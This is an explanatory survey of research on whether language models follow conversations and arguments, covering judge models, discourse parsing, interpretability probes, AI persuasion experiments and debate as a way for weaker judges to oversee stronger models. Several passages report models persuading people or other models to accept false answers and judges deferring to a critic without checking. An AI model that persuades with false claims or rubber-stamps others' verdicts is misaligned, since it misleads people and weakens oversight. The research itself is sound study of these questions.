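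Removing earlier turns is still a useful test, but the output may stay the same because those turns didn't matter, rather than because the model ignored them. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed parts of real chats and had four models, including GPT-5.2, write the next reply. GPT-5 then compared these replies with ones based on the full chat. Deleting the whole history clearly made the replies worse, but keeping only the most recent exchange often made little difference, partly because about 36% of users' later messages made sense on their own.

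Removing earlier turns sometimes even helped. In one chat, a user asked for code that used one method of data analysis, then later asked for a different method. When the model could see its previous answer, it copied over a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when that answer was removed. The history affected the model's output, but not in a way that showed good understanding.

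How a user divides information between turns can also affect how well a model performs, even when it shouldn't. Laban and colleagues gave models the same task either all at once or in pieces over several messages. According to *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which builds on that experiment, models did substantially worse when the task came in pieces, partly because they answered too early or made unsupported assumptions.

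In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judge models assessed a stronger model's answers while a critic model argued the other side. In the pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw the full debate or only the opening statements. They may have ignored the rebuttals, or the openings may have contained everything they needed. The paper favors the second explanation, since a judge that has seen and checked the critic's main point rarely needs the rest of the debate. Debates in which a rebuttal refutes the opening argument would better test whether judges follow the exchange.

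The same paper examines whether judges checked the arguments before reaching a correct verdict. With two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge checked them for 82% of its correct verdicts when only one side argued but for 31% when a critic took part, though its overall accuracy barely changed. The judge may have relied on the critic instead of checking the arguments itself, and its verdicts alone would not have revealed this.

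Removing a turn is informative only if the right answer depends on that turn. A judge can decide whether Ana gave a reason for Sunday opening from her first turn alone, so deleting later turns should not change that verdict. But whether she answered the cost objection depends on her remark about volunteers. If the researcher deletes that remark and ends the transcript there, a judge that still marks the objection as answered must be basing its verdict on something else.

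### Judges that keep to their own standard

A judge model can understand a change and still not adjust its verdict. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judge models that decide whether a request to an AI system is safe. Most of the material was single requests rather than dialogue, but the experiments help explain why a verdict might stay the same when it should change.

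For 194 English requests with recent slang or references to recent events, adding an explanation of the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.06 on average. Unrelated explanations had almost no effect. The judges could therefore use relevant new information and disregard irrelevant information.

Explanations of local terms did not consistently help on 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and more than 70% of the verdicts stayed the same. This is not necessarily a failure, because the explanations didn't change which requests were safe, and most of the judges could probably interpret the terms without them.

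The judges did much worse when the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe". One new definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even in a neutral request for information. On the multilingual items, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. The judges were as accurate with no definition as with the standard one, so they may not have been using that definition.

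The judges could follow definitions in other cases. When the instructions said that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified a set of sports-related requests perfectly. Alloula and colleagues then replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", kept the new definitions and removed any mention of safety. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, but still fewer than they should have. They had apparently understood the requests and definitions well enough to do better, but the word "unsafe" had led them to apply the standard they had learned in training.

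In a debate, a judge told to score Ana by particular rules might likewise apply its own idea of a good argument, and its scores would then barely change when the rules did. De Wynter and Yuan's judges may have done this when they scored how convincing an argument was or whether its reasons strengthened the thesis. Researchers could check by giving the criteria neutral names, or by reversing a rule and counting how many scores change.

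## What do tests of dialogue structure and of a model's internal workings add?

A judge that gives Ana the wrong score may have failed to follow the debate, or it may have applied its own standard for a good argument. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking the model which remark replies to which, whether one explains or corrects another, and what a speaker has left unsaid, instead of asking for a score. They can also examine the model's internal states while it reads.

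### Parsing the library debate

Dialogue discourse parsing means working out which remarks in a conversation connect and how. A common scheme is Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT), which Asher and Lascarides set out in 2003. Annotators split a conversation into units, usually clauses, then link each unit to one or more others and label each link. *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues, 2026) defines the labels. For example, an Acknowledgement shows that a speaker has accepted what the other speaker was trying to achieve, and a Correction corrects part of an earlier unit.

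The four turns of the library debate contain seven units. The table shows one reasonable parse and the answers of an imaginary parser.

| Unit | Reference parse | Parser's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana's claim that the library should open on Sundays | (nothing earlier to link to) | |
| 2. Her reason, that working people never get to use it | Explanation of 1 | Explanation of 1 |
| 3. Ben's objection about cost | Comment on 1 | Comment on 1 |
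| 4. His remark about phones | Continuation of 3 | Continuation of 3 |
| 5. Ana's point about volunteers | Correction of 3 | Correction of 4 |
| 6. Ben's "Fine, so it's not the money" | Acknowledgement of 5 | Comment on 5 |
| 7. Ben's "Good luck" | Comment on 5 | Comment on 5, Contrast with 6 |

Researchers usually score a parse with F1, which penalizes both missed and invented relations:

F1 = 2 × (correct relations) / (relations the parser gave + relations in the reference parse)

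The parser produced seven relations, and the reference has six. Five of the parser's links connect the right units, so its link score is 10 / 13, or 0.77. Four of those also have the right label, so its full score is 8 / 13, or 0.62.

In the reference parse, no later unit attaches to the remark about phones, meaning that Ana never answered it. The parser links her answer to that remark instead of the one about cost, and misses Ben's concession. These two mistakes would matter most to a judge, but F1 gives them the same weight as any others. The scheme also has no label for an objection. "Comment" is the closest fit for Ben's remark about cost, but another annotator might choose "Contrast".

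### How well models parse

*BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) combines 52 datasets in 16 languages into a benchmark with five tasks. Models must identify the function of words like "just" and "otherwise" in a sentence, reason about time, name the relation between two passages, put shuffled sentences back in order, and parse dialogues. The dialogues come from three collections: STAC (chats between players of an online board game), Molweni (technical help with the Ubuntu operating system) and MSDC (pairs of people building things in Minecraft).

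The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The supervised systems are smaller models trained on annotated dialogues, while GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 received only instructions.

| Dialogues | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best supervised system | Agreement between people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, links | 66.0 | 66.3 | 77.5 | 0.72 |
| STAC, full | 38.8 | 38.7 | 60.7 | 0.58 (labels only) |
| Molweni, links | 58.4 | 56.7 | 83.4 | 0.91 |
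| Molweni, full | 30.2 | 22.3 | 60.0 | 0.56 (labels only) |
| MSDC, links | 66.4 | 69.6 | 88.3 | not reported |
| MSDC, full | 31.9 | 34.2 | 79.5 | not reported |

Kappa and F1 are different measures, so we can't use the last column to judge whether a model did better or worse than a person. It shows that trained annotators agreed only moderately about the labels. The labels were also the main difficulty for the models. Dividing the full score by the link score gives the share of correct links that also had the right label. For GPT-5-mini, this was about 59% on STAC and 48% on MSDC, compared with 78% and 90% for the best supervised systems.

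GPT-5-mini was much better at arithmetic with dates than at working out the order of events in news stories. It was right 88% of the time when asked to sort activities by date or to say when a war ended if it began in 360 BC and lasted eight years. DeepSeek-R1 was right 63% of the time. On the news stories, GPT-5-mini's F1 was 43 for events in nearby sentences and 37 for events further apart. It could usually tell which of two events came first, but it did poorly when one event overlapped or included the other.

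Naming the relation between two passages was also hard. GPT-5-mini scored between 36 and 57 depending on the annotation scheme, compared with 65 to 83 for the best supervised system. It confused elaboration with simple conjunction, and causes with explanations.

Newer models do better when given examples. In 2026, Tomisaki and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on the English Minecraft dialogues. Its average F1, weighted by how common each relation was, was 0.42 with instructions alone, 0.57 with one complete annotated dialogue as an example, and 0.73 with four. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, trained on 288 annotated dialogues, scored 0.79. Stronger models than GPT-5.5 are now available, so the remaining gap may have closed.

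On written text, prompted models still score far below models trained for the task. In *Worth Their Weights?*, Gessler and Zeldes (2026) had models divide newspaper articles into units and arrange them in a tree. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 28.2 out of 100 even with worked examples in its prompt, while the best trained model scored 55.1. DeepSeek produced unreadable output for 9 of the 38 articles, which each counted as zero. However, a large Qwen model running on software that prevented formatting errors scored only 24.0.

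### Can you follow a conversation without knowing the labels?

Most people couldn't produce any of these parses. Someone who followed the library debate perfectly might not know whether Ben's remark about phones is a Continuation or a Comment. A model may likewise score low only because it hasn't learned the conventions linguists use.

There is good evidence that this explains many of the errors. In *BeDiscovER*, GPT-5-mini had to choose one of four functions for the word "otherwise". It was right 36% of the time when it saw only the names of the functions, and 72% when it also had a definition and an example of each. Much of the gain presumably came from a better understanding of what the names meant, rather than of the sentences themselves.

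The Minecraft results are similar. Annotators use the label "Narration" for things that happen in the order the speakers describe them, and they often apply it to instructions several units apart. In one dialogue, they linked "Now remove the middle brick" to the announcement four units earlier that the pair would be building horseshoes. GPT-5.5's F1 on this relation was 0.00 without examples and 0.68 with four example dialogues. Without examples, GPT-5.5 could surely identify the order of the instructions, but it couldn't predict where annotators would draw a link.

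Gessler and Zeldes' results support the same conclusion. A trained model with only 400 million parameters scored 52.5 on the newspaper articles, almost twice DeepSeek V4 Pro's score. It seems unlikely that the small model understood the articles better.

Defenders of these tests can reply that the labels mark ordinary distinctions. A reader can see without any linguistics that Ben accepted Ana's point about money, and a reader who doesn't see it has missed part of the conversation. So researchers can ask about the relations in everyday language. *QADiscourse* (2020) turns relations into question-answer pairs, with one unit in the question and the other in the answer. The explanation in Ana's first turn might become "Why should the library open on Sundays?" with the answer "Because people who work all week never get to use it." The question templates cover most of the relations in the Penn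 Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a large collection of annotated newspaper text.

Another option is to teach a model the conventions and look at the errors that remain. Given four example dialogues, GPT-5.5 still scored 0.60 on Corrections, such as a player saying they meant left, not right, while the trained parser scored 0.72. Unfamiliar vocabulary is less likely to explain that gap, although four dialogues may not be enough to learn every convention.

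It also seems likely that some link errors are real failures to follow the conversation, because saying which remark answers which requires no technical terms. But the Narration example shows that annotators have conventions for links too.

A high score doesn't prove much either. Tomisaki and colleagues gave their trained English parser the correct relations among the earlier units but replaced the text of those units with the word "[MASKED]". Its F1 fell only from 0.81 to 0.75. When they kept the text and removed the relations instead, F1 fell to 0.38. The parser could therefore achieve most of its score using only the newest remark and the pattern of earlier labels. Minecraft dialogues are very regular, with an instruction, then an action, then something like "Great!", so the earlier labels make the next relation much easier to predict. The fall to 0.38 may exaggerate how much the parser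 needed the labels, because it had always had them in training.

Parsers can also depend on single words. The researchers removed several common markers from a Japanese translation of the same dialogues. Removing "demo", which means "but", cut the parser's F1 on Contrast from 0.73 to 0.11, while removing most of the others had little effect. A parser like this might recognize a contrast when Ben says "but" and miss it when he leaves the word out.

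### Asking for the grounds of a label

A model can label a relation correctly by relying on a word like "but", so some researchers ask it several linked questions about the same relation. *Discursive Socratic Questioning* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such test, DiSQ. It is similar to a test in which researchers add a flaw to a conversation and give a judge credit only if it correctly identifies the flaw.

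DiSQ combines three scores. The targeted score measures whether the model correctly answers questions about the key events that connect two passages. For Ana's first turn, a question might be whether working people's lack of access is a reason to open on Sundays. The counterfactual score measures whether the model is misled by irrelevant questions, such as whether the lack of access happened after the library opened on Sundays. The consistency score measures whether the model gives compatible answers to equivalent questions. For example, it should answer the first question the same way as whether Sunday opening is supported by the lack of access. A model that noticed only the word "because" could name the relation correctly but still fail these questions.

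The best GPT model at the time reached only 41% of the ideal score on newspaper text from the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB). Models did better when a connecting word made the relation between two pieces of text explicit. These results are out of date, but the questions would be just as useful for testing a current judge.

### Recovering what a speaker left out

Ana's argument depends on premises she never states. De Wynter and Yuan's criterion C-0 covers only whether a speaker gives reasons, but in argument reconstruction a model must write out every premise, stated or not, so that together they lead to the conclusion. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that does this for arguments from debate handbooks, newspaper columns and language models. GPT-5.2 classified about 41% of the premises in the system's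 reconstructions as unstated in the original texts.

The system works in a loop:

1. A language model checks the argument for fallacies and writes a list of premises and a conclusion.
2. The model translates the list into formal logic, and a separate program checks whether the premises imply the conclusion.
3. The program removes any premises that the proof never uses.
4. The model translates the result back into English and judges whether it is faithful to the original, meaning accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises.
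5. If the reconstruction fails a check, the model tries again with feedback.

Step 2 tests logic strictly, but it is a weak test of understanding because anyone can make Ana's argument valid by adding the premise "If people who work all week never get to use the library, it should open on Sundays." Ryu and colleagues deliberately add premises of this kind when the original argument isn't deductive. The added premise fits what Ana meant, but it leaves out her assumption that these people are free on Sundays and would come.

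For example, an older system's reconstructions were all valid, but a judge model preferred them to the new system's in only 21% of comparisons, not counting ties. The older system had turned most inductive arguments, whose premises make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, into deductive ones.

Ryu and colleagues also asked models to reconstruct arguments from a single prompt. GPT-5.2's reconstructions were valid 81% of the time when it reasoned at length and 52% when it didn't. The judge model preferred its long-reasoning reconstructions to those from the new system 49% of the time, so the two were about equally faithful. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reconstructions were valid 61% of the time and preferred 48% of the time. A human expert agreed with the judge model on 89% of 120 sampled comparisons.

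These preferences are only relative. They don't measure what share of the unstated premises any model recovered, because nobody wrote out the correct premises in advance. A similar test would still suit debates well. A researcher could ask a judge what Ana is assuming, then check whether the answer mentions people's free time on Sundays before asking the judge to score her argument.

### Finding the connections that respond to "so" and "but"

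The tests described so far rely on what a model writes. Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, used activation patching to find out which parts of a model handle discourse relations. This method replaces some of the numbers a model computes as it reads, called activations, with those it computes for a different text to see what changes.

Miao and Kan's model had to complete a sentence by choosing between two endings. "Bob is hungry, so" should lead to "he goes to the canteen", while "Bob is hungry, but" should lead to "the canteen is closed". The experiment went as follows:

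1. Run the model on both versions and record its activations.
2. Run the "but" version again, replacing the activation that passes along one internal connection with its value from the "so" version.
3. Measure how far this moves the model towards the canteen visit.
4. Repeat for every connection, rank them by their effect, and patch the top ones together.

If L is the model's score for the canteen visit minus its score for the closed canteen, then

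effect of a connection = L("but" version, patched) − L("but" version)

share recovered = L("but" version, top connections patched) / L("so" version)

Testing every connection separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects with calculus, which was about a thousand times faster.

In GPT-2 medium, about 200 connections, or 0.2% of the total, recovered around 90% of the model's behavior. The same number of randomly chosen connections recovered almost none of it. But the connections behind an unrelated task, completing "Mary gave a beer to" with the right name, recovered about half. Much of the model's behavior may therefore have come from general mechanisms for choosing the next words.

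Connections found with newspaper text also worked on other collections, but they worked least well on the board game chats, where 100 connections recovered only about 50%. In one failure, a player wrote "yay!!!!!" and then gave as a reason that they no longer cared who won. Sentences like that are common in real conversations but rare in newspapers.

GPT-2 medium is very small and old, and Miao and Kan had to train it on the task first. After that training, it was right about 80% of the time. Some of the connections may have acquired their role during the training. The two versions of each sentence also differ in one connecting word, so the connections could be responding to that word rather than to the relation. Ana's reply about volunteers has no such word, so a listener has to infer that it answers the cost objection.

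In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) partly addressed both problems. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B fill a gap with "able" or "unable". The right word is "able" in "John studied hard, so he was ___", but "unable" in "She breaks rules, so she was ___ to join the team". A model therefore has to combine the connecting word with what the first clause says. Llama did this well, with an F1 of 0.96, and Mistral scored 0.80.

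Patching Llama's early and middle layers at "so" or "yet" changed its answer. At the last word, patching flipped the answer around layer 15 of 32. Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that the model first registers what the connecting word signals, then combines it with the rest of the sentence, and that later layers mostly pass the decision on. One would hope to find at least this kind of process in a model that understood the sentence. However, the test set had only 30 pairs of short sentences, which are very different from a debate.

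### Reading persuasion from activations

Patching changes a model's activations, while a linear probe only reads them. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, used probes to follow persuasion through a conversation:

1. GPT-4o wrote conversations in which one speaker tried to persuade another, with about 100 examples of each outcome and of each strategy.
2. Llama 3.2 3B read them, and the researchers recorded its activations at one layer.
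3. They trained a simple formula to predict the label from the activations, leaving Llama itself unchanged.
4. They applied the formula after each turn of new conversations.

With two outcomes, the formula amounts to

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A separate probe predicted whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility.

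The researchers tried the probes on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. The success probe worked best around the middle of a conversation, on the turns where people usually said whether they would give. In one conversation, its estimate fell sharply when the listener said "I choose my own charities independently", then rose at "Have a nice day!", although the listener hadn't changed their mind. The probe seems to have responded partly to a friendly tone. Its accuracy is also hard to interpret. Most of the original conversations ended in success and GPT-4.1 wrote additional failures, so the probe could have scored higher by distinguishing machine-written conversations from human ones.

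On strategy, the probe came closer to the labels of a reference model, GPT-4.1 Nano, than Llama did when prompted directly. That could mean Llama's activations held information about strategy that it didn't use in its answers. But the probe was trained on about 100 labelled examples per strategy, while Llama was given none. Being close to the reference also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the researchers found a kappa of only 0.33 between GPT-4 and a human annotator on the strategies.

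Even an accurate probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. The probe is a separately trained program, and it may combine the model's activations in a way the model never does.

Researchers can check by changing the activations, as they did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They could train a probe to detect whether Ben has dropped the cost objection, test it on debates with different topics and wording, and then shift the judge's activations in the direction the probe associates with a concession. If the judge's answers didn't change, the probe would have found something the judge wasn't using. If the judge changed its answer about whether Ben had conceded but gave Ana the same score, it would be tracking the concession without using it to raise her score.

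## Can a model argue well without understanding the argument?

De Wynter and Yuan concluded that a model can argue successfully without understanding the argument. They did not test the same model in both roles, but the claim could still be true.

A debater that received only the motion, "The library should open on Sundays", and never saw a word Ben wrote could still produce fluent paragraphs about literacy, working parents and what other towns do. Ben couldn't answer all of it, and a listener who wasn't paying close attention would notice that one side gave far more reasons. Persuasion is an effect on the listener, and the listener may supply most of the connection between an argument and the objection it is supposed to answer. Bender and Koller's octopus managed small talk for much the same reason. This account would also fit complaints from people in de Wynter and Yuan's study that the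 model wrote too much, too fast.

The opposing case, that arguing well is evidence of understanding, rests on rebuttal. A debater that can't see Ben's turns will keep arguing about money after he has dropped the subject. Suppose Ben has five plausible objections at each turn, and the debater guesses at random which one to answer. It would guess right ten times in a row about once in ten million debates. If the motion is also new, so that the model can't have memorized a similar debate, the best explanation for ten relevant replies is that it followed what Ben said. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues more broadly that imitating the steps of human reasoning is itself reasoning, because it can produce new information. That would not persuade Searle, but it fits the view that understanding is an ability.

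Models have debated about as well as people since at least 2024, when *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* reported 200 matches between AI systems and ten people on 66 Chinese motions. But winning a debate doesn't show that the rebuttals were relevant or well reasoned. For *ArgBench* (2026), three people rated counterarguments that four models wrote in response to posts on ChangeMyView. The models did slightly better at opposing the post than at giving reasons for their own position.

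Both claims could be true, because persuading people may not require relevant rebuttals. The table shows what a debater on Ana's side would need to know to use different methods.

| What the debater does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|
| Lists twenty facts in favor of Sunday opening | The motion |
| Sounds confident | Nothing about the debate |
| Appeals to Ben as a retired accountant | A description of Ben |
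| Answers the phone objection when Ben raises it | Ben's last turn |
| Objects when Ben returns to money after dropping it | The whole exchange |

Only the last two require the debater to follow the conversation, so it matters which methods made models persuasive.

### How persuasive are models in conversation?

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, held 600 debates with 900 participants, who each argued with GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. In half of the debates, one side received personal details about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the motion before and after the debate.

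When GPT-4 had these details, the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without them. GPT-4 was therefore the more persuasive in 64.4% of the debates that weren't ties (odds of 1.812 to 1, or 1.812 / 2.812). Without the details, its odds were 21.9% higher than a person's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the details than without them. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error, which raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that tailoring the arguments made them more persuasive.

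In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion using questions with correct answers. Their first experiment had 1,242 participants, some of whom took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding. For each question, the persuader had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

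When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). Some quiz takers would have chosen those answers anyway, so the gaps are more informative than the percentages. Claude's influence weakened during the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not.

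*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Personalization added 0.43 points.

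*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with much stronger human opponents. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still shifted listeners' views more than the debaters did.

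Forty-three of these debaters came back for a second round after practicing against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The researchers added a version of the AI that had to write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Points behind unrestricted AI |
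|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

Other studies have found that models persuade no better than people, or worse. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation in results to context. The results above are therefore best read as evidence of what models can do under favorable conditions, mostly in text chats with paid participants.

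### Relevant replies or more facts?

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when it was restricted, which suggests that the advantage came from writing more and faster. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far listeners' views shifted. It also predicted which of the human groups were more persuasive.

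A model can list facts about a topic without understanding the conversation. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that a model can persuade people without this understanding. Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the message had 66% to 71% of the effect of a conversation even though it couldn't respond to anything the reader thought. The rest of the effect may not come from relevant replies, because a conversation also gives the model room for more facts.

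Claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models argued for true and false answers equally well when people were unsure, but had less success with false answers when people were already confident of the truth. A listener who can't tell whether a claim is true may also have trouble telling whether it answers the objection.

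However, the number of facts doesn't explain everything. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them. The debaters must have compensated, perhaps by choosing better facts or fitting them to the listener. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It wrote less than the human debaters and did at least as well, so volume can't have been its advantage.

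The evidence is mixed on whether confident language explains why AI did better than people. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction. In the 2026 study, however, the AI used fewer intensifying words than people did, and adjusting for such language did not reduce its advantage.

Some evidence suggests that models adapt to the other person. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had three models reply to posts on ChangeMyView and compared the replies with human ones that had changed the poster's view. The models closely matched what the poster was trying to do, such as share knowledge or build trust. Crowdworkers found the models' replies more agreeable and consistently preferred them. A model has to read a post to match it in this way, but it could match Ben's tone and still miss that he had dropped an objection. *Large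 Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) concludes that models persuade people without working out what they think and using that to choose what to say.

A more direct test would swap the replies. Two listeners argue with a model about the same motion, and a third person reads one listener's objections next to the replies the model wrote to the other. The swapped replies have the same style and about as many facts as the originals, but they don't fit the objections. If they persuade people as well as the originals do, persuasion in that setting does not depend on following the conversation. If they do much worse, the model's grasp of the exchange was helping it persuade.

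### Producing and judging in the same model

A model that persuades people without giving relevant replies may still understand the argument. One way to test this is to have the same model both produce text and judge it.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested language and image models by having them produce a response to a task, then pick the right response from several options or answer questions about what they had produced. Compared with people, the models were better at producing responses than at the tests of understanding. The paper proposes that, unlike people's, the models' ability to generate may not depend on understanding. The models it tested are now several generations old.

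Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why such a gap would matter. A teacher can test whether a student understands haiku with a few questions, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will give a wrong definition and write bad haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation f of a concept as a rule that labels every possible example right or wrong, with f* as the correct one. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for any interpretation f that a person might have,

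f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

Only people who understand the concept get every question in S right. But a model might misunderstand it in a way no person would and still answer them all correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call the other questions it then gets wrong potemkins, after the fake villages. Similarly, in a debate, ten relevant rebuttals would convince us that a person had followed the conversation, but only because we know how people who haven't followed it tend to behave.

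"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they were wrong about 28% of the time when deciding whether something was an example, and 40% of the time when writing or editing one. The paper gives the first error rate as 0.55 because it doubles the rate so that random guessing equals 1.

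In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme. This is the reverse of the gap that de Wynter and Yuan describe, because the model was better at judging the line than at writing it.

The models also wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, then classified them in a separate request. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini less than 2%. In another test, each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, sometimes incorrectly on request, and graded its own answers. o3-mini's grades were inconsistent with its answers about a third of the time. Since o3-mini was almost perfectly consistent on one test and very inconsistent on the other, the results must depend heavily on the procedure. A model that understood a concept could also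 fail the second test by making an arithmetic mistake or by failing to write a wrong answer when asked for one.

The main weakness is that the tasks may not be equally hard. People also find it easier to recite a definition than to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this by requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, before crediting it with understanding. Models that met this standard did only modestly better on further questions. But the researchers didn't give people the same tasks, and only argued from examples that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also criticizes the lack of a human baseline. It still takes the results as some evidence that models generalize badly, based on a guess that people would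 do better.

A gap between producing and judging is therefore informative only if it is larger than the gap for people on the same two tasks. De Wynter and Yuan's comparison also lacks this human baseline. Writing a persuasive paragraph about cats is very different from applying seven scoring criteria to a transcript, and nobody knows how well their volunteer debaters would have done at the scoring.

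The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably make far fewer mistakes on such short tasks. But newer models still have trouble checking definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions with deliberate errors, and every model missed 69 of them. In another 78 cases, both models that reasoned before answering accepted a false definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected.

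Claude Opus 4.6, for example, accepted a definition that left out when a computer loads pages into memory. In its reasoning, the model added the missing condition, "only when they are referenced", and then rated the definition as correct. This looks more like generous reading than ignorance of the concept. A judge model could make the same mistake in a debate by filling in a premise that Ana never stated and giving her credit for it.

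A model that persuades well also won't necessarily assess other people's arguments well. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) had models try to persuade each other and measured how much the listener changed its position, as a share of the most it could have changed. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were about equally persuasive, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to persuasion when the other model argued for something false. Part of that difference could come from a trained reluctance to give way rather than better assessment of the arguments.

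### Judging or counting votes?

Models that debate a question and then settle on an answer may appear to have weighed the arguments when they have only followed the majority. Suppose five models debate whether Ana answered the cost objection, and three answer yes and two answer no. A model that reads all five opinions and adopts the majority answer could be right without having assessed any of the arguments.

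When models debate, the majority is often wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) covers debates on six benchmarks, and the minority had the right answer in 25.5% of those that ended in disagreement. Asking a model to decide when to overrule the majority gave worse results than counting votes.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Judge?*, try to separate the two by keeping only the best-supported argument for each answer. In the example, a model would see one argument that Ana answered the objection and one that she didn't, but not how many debaters took each side. This also keeps the text short, so the model can't be confused by a long transcript.

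Wang and colleagues found that models were prone to accept plausible misinformation on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks, models showed some ability to pick out the better argument, but this ability was fragile under pressure. This difference would be expected if models can check steps in the text more easily than facts outside it. The method also depends on selecting the best-supported argument for each answer, so a poor selection could make a good judge look bad.

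By this account, a judge should find it easier to decide whether Ben dropped an objection than whether Sunday staff really cost double.

### Do persuasive debaters help a weaker judge?

AI safety researchers care about arguing and judging because debate could help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems could debate a question, and a weaker judge could decide between them. This works only if being right makes it easier to win.

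*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Each debater argued for one of two answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For weaker model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. When the researchers selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, the judges became more accurate.

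In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's persuasiveness made people less accurate whenever it argued for a wrong answer, but nobody in the quiz argued back. In Khan and colleagues' debates, both sides became more persuasive, and this apparently helped the side with the truth more, since that side could quote supporting passages.

An opposing debater doesn't always help a judge reach the right answer. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), small models often persuaded a judge from the same model family to accept a false claim with high confidence, using a single argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer unopposed. On code and logic problems, debate significantly improved the judge's accuracy in three of five model pairings. Debate helped when the critic was better than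 the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims.
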